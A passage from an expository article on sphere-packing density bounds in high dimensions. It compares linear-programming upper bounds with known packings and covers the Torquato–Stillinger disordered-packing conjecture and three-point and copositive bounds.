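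| Klartag, 2025, with Rezvyakova's constant | d²/(2e) | 184,000 | all large |
| Abuya and colleagues, 2026 | c d² log log d | | a sparse sequence |
| Gargava and colleagues, 2026 | c d² log log d | | all large |

The last gain is tiny in practice, since log log d is about 1.9 at d = 1,000 and only 5.4 at d = 10^100. Gargava and colleagues say their bound is still the best general lower bound for all packings, including irregular ones.

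Lattices may not be able to do much better. Venkatesh has conjectured that no lattice packing's density exceeds d² · 2^(−d) by more than a power of log d, because a lattice in d dimensions has only about d² degrees of freedom. If so, lattice packings have exponent 1, and any packing with a better exponent must be irregular.

### The gap in dimension 1,000

With the o(1) terms ignored, the two bounds at d = 1,000 are

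- upper: 2^(−604.4), or about 1.1 × 10^(−182)
- lower: (1,000²/(2e)) · 2^(−1,000), or about 1.7 × 10^(−296).

The upper bound is about 7 × 10^113 times the lower bound. OpenAI reduced the difference between the two exponents by 1.3 per cent, from 0.4009 to 0.3956.

The gap looks much smaller when measured as a distance. For the same number of centres per unit volume, the upper bound would allow the nearest centres to be about 30 per cent further apart than in the packings that the lower bound provides. This figure tends to 32 per cent as the dimension grows.

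Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues computed the linear program's bound in dimension 1,024 as 2^(−587.5), which allows a comparison without o(1) terms. The doubled-radius argument guarantees a density of 2^(−1,024) there, so the bound is about 10^131 times the guaranteed density.

### The gap in lower dimensions

In dimensions below 100, the densest known packings are explicit constructions, and they are far denser than 2^(−d). The table uses values that Zubrilina collected. Its upper bounds apply to all packings, and from dimension 17 on they are numerical values of the Cohn–Elkies bound.

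| Dimension | Densest known lattice | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0495 | 0.0797 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0147 | 0.0250 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.00323 | 0.00713 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| 40 | 1.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.88 × 10⁻⁶ | 53 |
| 48 | 2.32 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 |
| 56 | 5.36 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁸ | 460 |
| 64 | 1.33 × 10⁻¹² | 1.31 × 10⁻⁹ | 990 |
| 72 | 1.46 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.74 × 10⁻¹¹ | 460 |

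The ratio rises unevenly because some dimensions, such as 48 and 72, have unusually good lattices. In a few dimensions, an irregular packing is slightly denser than the best known lattice.

We can learn little about the limit from these lattices. The one in dimension 72 has density 2^(−0.592d), which is higher than 2^(−0.6044d). OpenAI's theorem implies that packings with density 2^(−0.592d) cannot exist in arbitrarily high dimensions.

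Aubrun reports that even among lattices, mathematicians know the densest packing only in dimensions up to 9 and in dimension 24, and that they settled dimension 9 only recently. In dimension 9, the best lattice has density 0.1458, while the upper bound for all packings is 0.1911.

### Torquato and Stillinger's conjecture

Salvatore Torquato and Frank Stillinger conjectured that disordered packings in high dimensions are exponentially denser than 2^(−d). They began with the distances between centres.

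The pair correlation function g(r) compares the number of centres at distance r from a given centre with the number that the average density would predict. In a packing, g(r) is zero for r below 1 and never negative. There is also a condition on its Fourier transform. If ρ is the number of centres per unit of volume, the structure factor is

S = 1 + ρ · (the Fourier transform of g − 1).

It measures how strongly each wave is present in the arrangement, so it cannot be negative either.

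If there are no correlations beyond distance 1, then g(r) = 1 there, and S equals 1 − ρv_d at frequency zero. So ρ is at most 1/v_d, and the density is at most 2^(−d). A real packing achieves this density. Balls arrive at random places, and each is kept only if it overlaps no earlier arrival, including rejected ones.

If each ball also touches Z others on average, the value of S at frequency zero becomes 1 + Z − 2^d φ, where φ is the density, so φ can rise to (1 + Z)/2^d. But if Z is greater than d/2, S becomes negative at frequencies just above zero. The best density therefore occurs at Z = d/2 and equals (d + 2)/2^(d+1). Vanoni and colleagues note that mathematicians have since proved that disordered packings reach a density of this order.

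Torquato and Stillinger then added a narrow gap just beyond distance 1, in which there are no centres. This allows Z to grow exponentially, roughly as 2^(0.2213d), and the density becomes

2^(−(0.7787 + o(1))d), where 0.7787 is (3 − log₂ e)/2.

At d = 1,000 the leading term is more than 10^61 times the density from Klartag's bound.

Nobody has shown that a packing with this pair correlation exists. The conditions on g and S are necessary, but they involve only pairs of centres. Torquato and Stillinger conjectured that these conditions are also sufficient in high dimensions. They expected correlations among three or more centres to add almost no information beyond the density and g.

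Some evidence supports this. Real packings achieve the first two patterns, at least to leading order. In simulations of randomly jammed balls, the correlations weaken from dimension 3 to dimension 6. However, neither pattern has an exponent below 1, so they do not test the exponential gain that the conjecture predicts.

### What the 2026 work adds

Vanoni and colleagues investigated what limits the exponent to 0.7787. They tried extra shells of neighbours, partly filled gaps, smooth peaks and other changes close to distance 1. With a fixed number of these features, the exponent stayed the same, because the structure factor was first at risk of becoming negative at about the same frequency. The exponent can change only if the number of features grows with the dimension.

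Their explicit example has about d/4 shells of neighbours, or 25 in dimension 101. The shells lie between distance 1 and a cutoff that approaches 2 in high dimensions, and there are no correlations beyond the cutoff. The example satisfies all the conditions at exponent 0.6226.

The best exponent for any pattern is 0.6044, because this problem has the same best value as the linear program. Vanoni and colleagues credit the proof that the two values are equal to Cohn, de Laat and Salmon. They add that, in every dimension, we can get as close as we like to LP_d using functions g that are constant on finitely many bands and equal to 1 beyond some radius. They have promised detailed proofs of this result and the 0.6226 example in later papers.

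Packings are still only conjectured to match these patterns, and in low dimensions some allowed patterns have no matching packing. In dimension 12, for instance, some allowed patterns are within 1 per cent of LP₁₂, but the best upper bound on packings is 4.85 per cent below LP₁₂, so no packing can have those patterns. For the conjecture to hold, such obstacles must disappear as the dimension grows.

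The exponent 0.7787 has also appeared in proofs that limit the Cohn–Elkies method, including Edwin's. Vanoni and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that the exponent is robust. It is weak evidence that packings this dense exist, because those proofs show only that the Cohn–Elkies method cannot rule them out. In its general form, the conjecture now gives 0.6044 instead, the best exponent that any pattern of pairs allows. If that form is true, OpenAI's upper bound has the correct exponent. If Venkatesh is also right about lattices, the densest packings are exponentially denser than any lattice packing.

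### Bounds that look beyond pairs

OpenAI's limit of 0.6044 applies to every Cohn–Elkies function, so a better upper bound needs more information than the distances between pairs of sphere centres. Three-point bounds also use the triangles formed by three centres. Cohn, de Laat and Salmon introduced a three-point bound for sphere packing in 2022.

*Optimization hierarchies for extremal geometry through complete positivity* (Bekker, 2026) shows another way past the limit. The Cohn–Elkies proof adds up f(x − y) over all pairs of centres and requires f̂ to be nonnegative. That condition keeps the sum nonnegative even if we multiply each term by weights of either sign attached to x and y. But negative weights never occur in a packing, because every centre has weight 1.

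Bekker therefore adds a second function, g, whose sum must be nonnegative only when all the weights are nonnegative. Such a function is called copositive. If f̂(0) = 1 and f + g is at most zero beyond distance 1, the same proof gives

centres per unit of volume ≤ f(0) + g(0).

With g = 0 this is the Cohn–Elkies bound. Bekker proves that the best choice of f and g gives the exact maximum density in every dimension from 2 upwards. But testing whether a function is copositive is very hard in general, so Bekker replaces the test with a sequence of easier, stricter ones, whose bounds converge to the maximum density. Cohn and Salmon had already proved convergence for a different sequence, the moment hierarchy, which considers larger and larger groups of centres.

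So far, these methods have produced only modest gains. Jumagulov (2026) reports in *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36* that the three-point bound improves on the linear program by 4.85 per cent in dimension 12 and 0.79 per cent in dimension 16. By July 2026, nobody had reported a three-point calculation above dimension 16. Bekker found new functions that the copositive method allows, but none improved on the Cohn–Elkies bound.

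Three-point bounds have nevertheless helped prove that the linear program's bound is not exact. By July 2026, mathematicians had proved this in dimensions 3, 4, 5, 6, 12 and 16. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, then added dimensions 10 and 11 by raising the lower limits on LP_d above the three-point bounds. The table also includes their limits in dimensions 9 and 13, with three-point bounds from Zubrilina. All values are densities divided by v_d.

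| Dimension | Lower limit on the linear program | Three-point bound on packings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05804 | 0.05794 | 0.18% |
| 10 | 0.05643 | 0.05624 | 0.35% |
| 11 | 0.05773 | 0.05665 | 1.92% |
| 13 | 0.06644 | 0.06607 | 0.56% |

Zubrilina's figures imply that the program is not exact in dimensions 9 and 13 either, though Huang and colleagues did not claim a result for those dimensions.

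Proving that the linear program is not exact becomes harder in higher dimensions. Jumagulov showed that in dimension 36 the program can never give a bound below 32.9 times the density of the best known packing. Its computed bound is about 52 times that density, so a proof using Jumagulov's limit would need a bound on packings about 37 per cent lower than the computed one. In dimension 16, the three-point gain was less than 1 per cent.

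Two data points, in dimensions 12 and 16, are too few to show how the three-point gain behaves as d grows. The gain would change the exponent only if it grew exponentially with d. The convergence theorems do not show whether it does, because they hold the dimension fixed while the groups of centres grow or the tests become more accurate. The group size or accuracy needed for a good bound may rise with the dimension, so convergence alone gives no exponent better than 0.6044.
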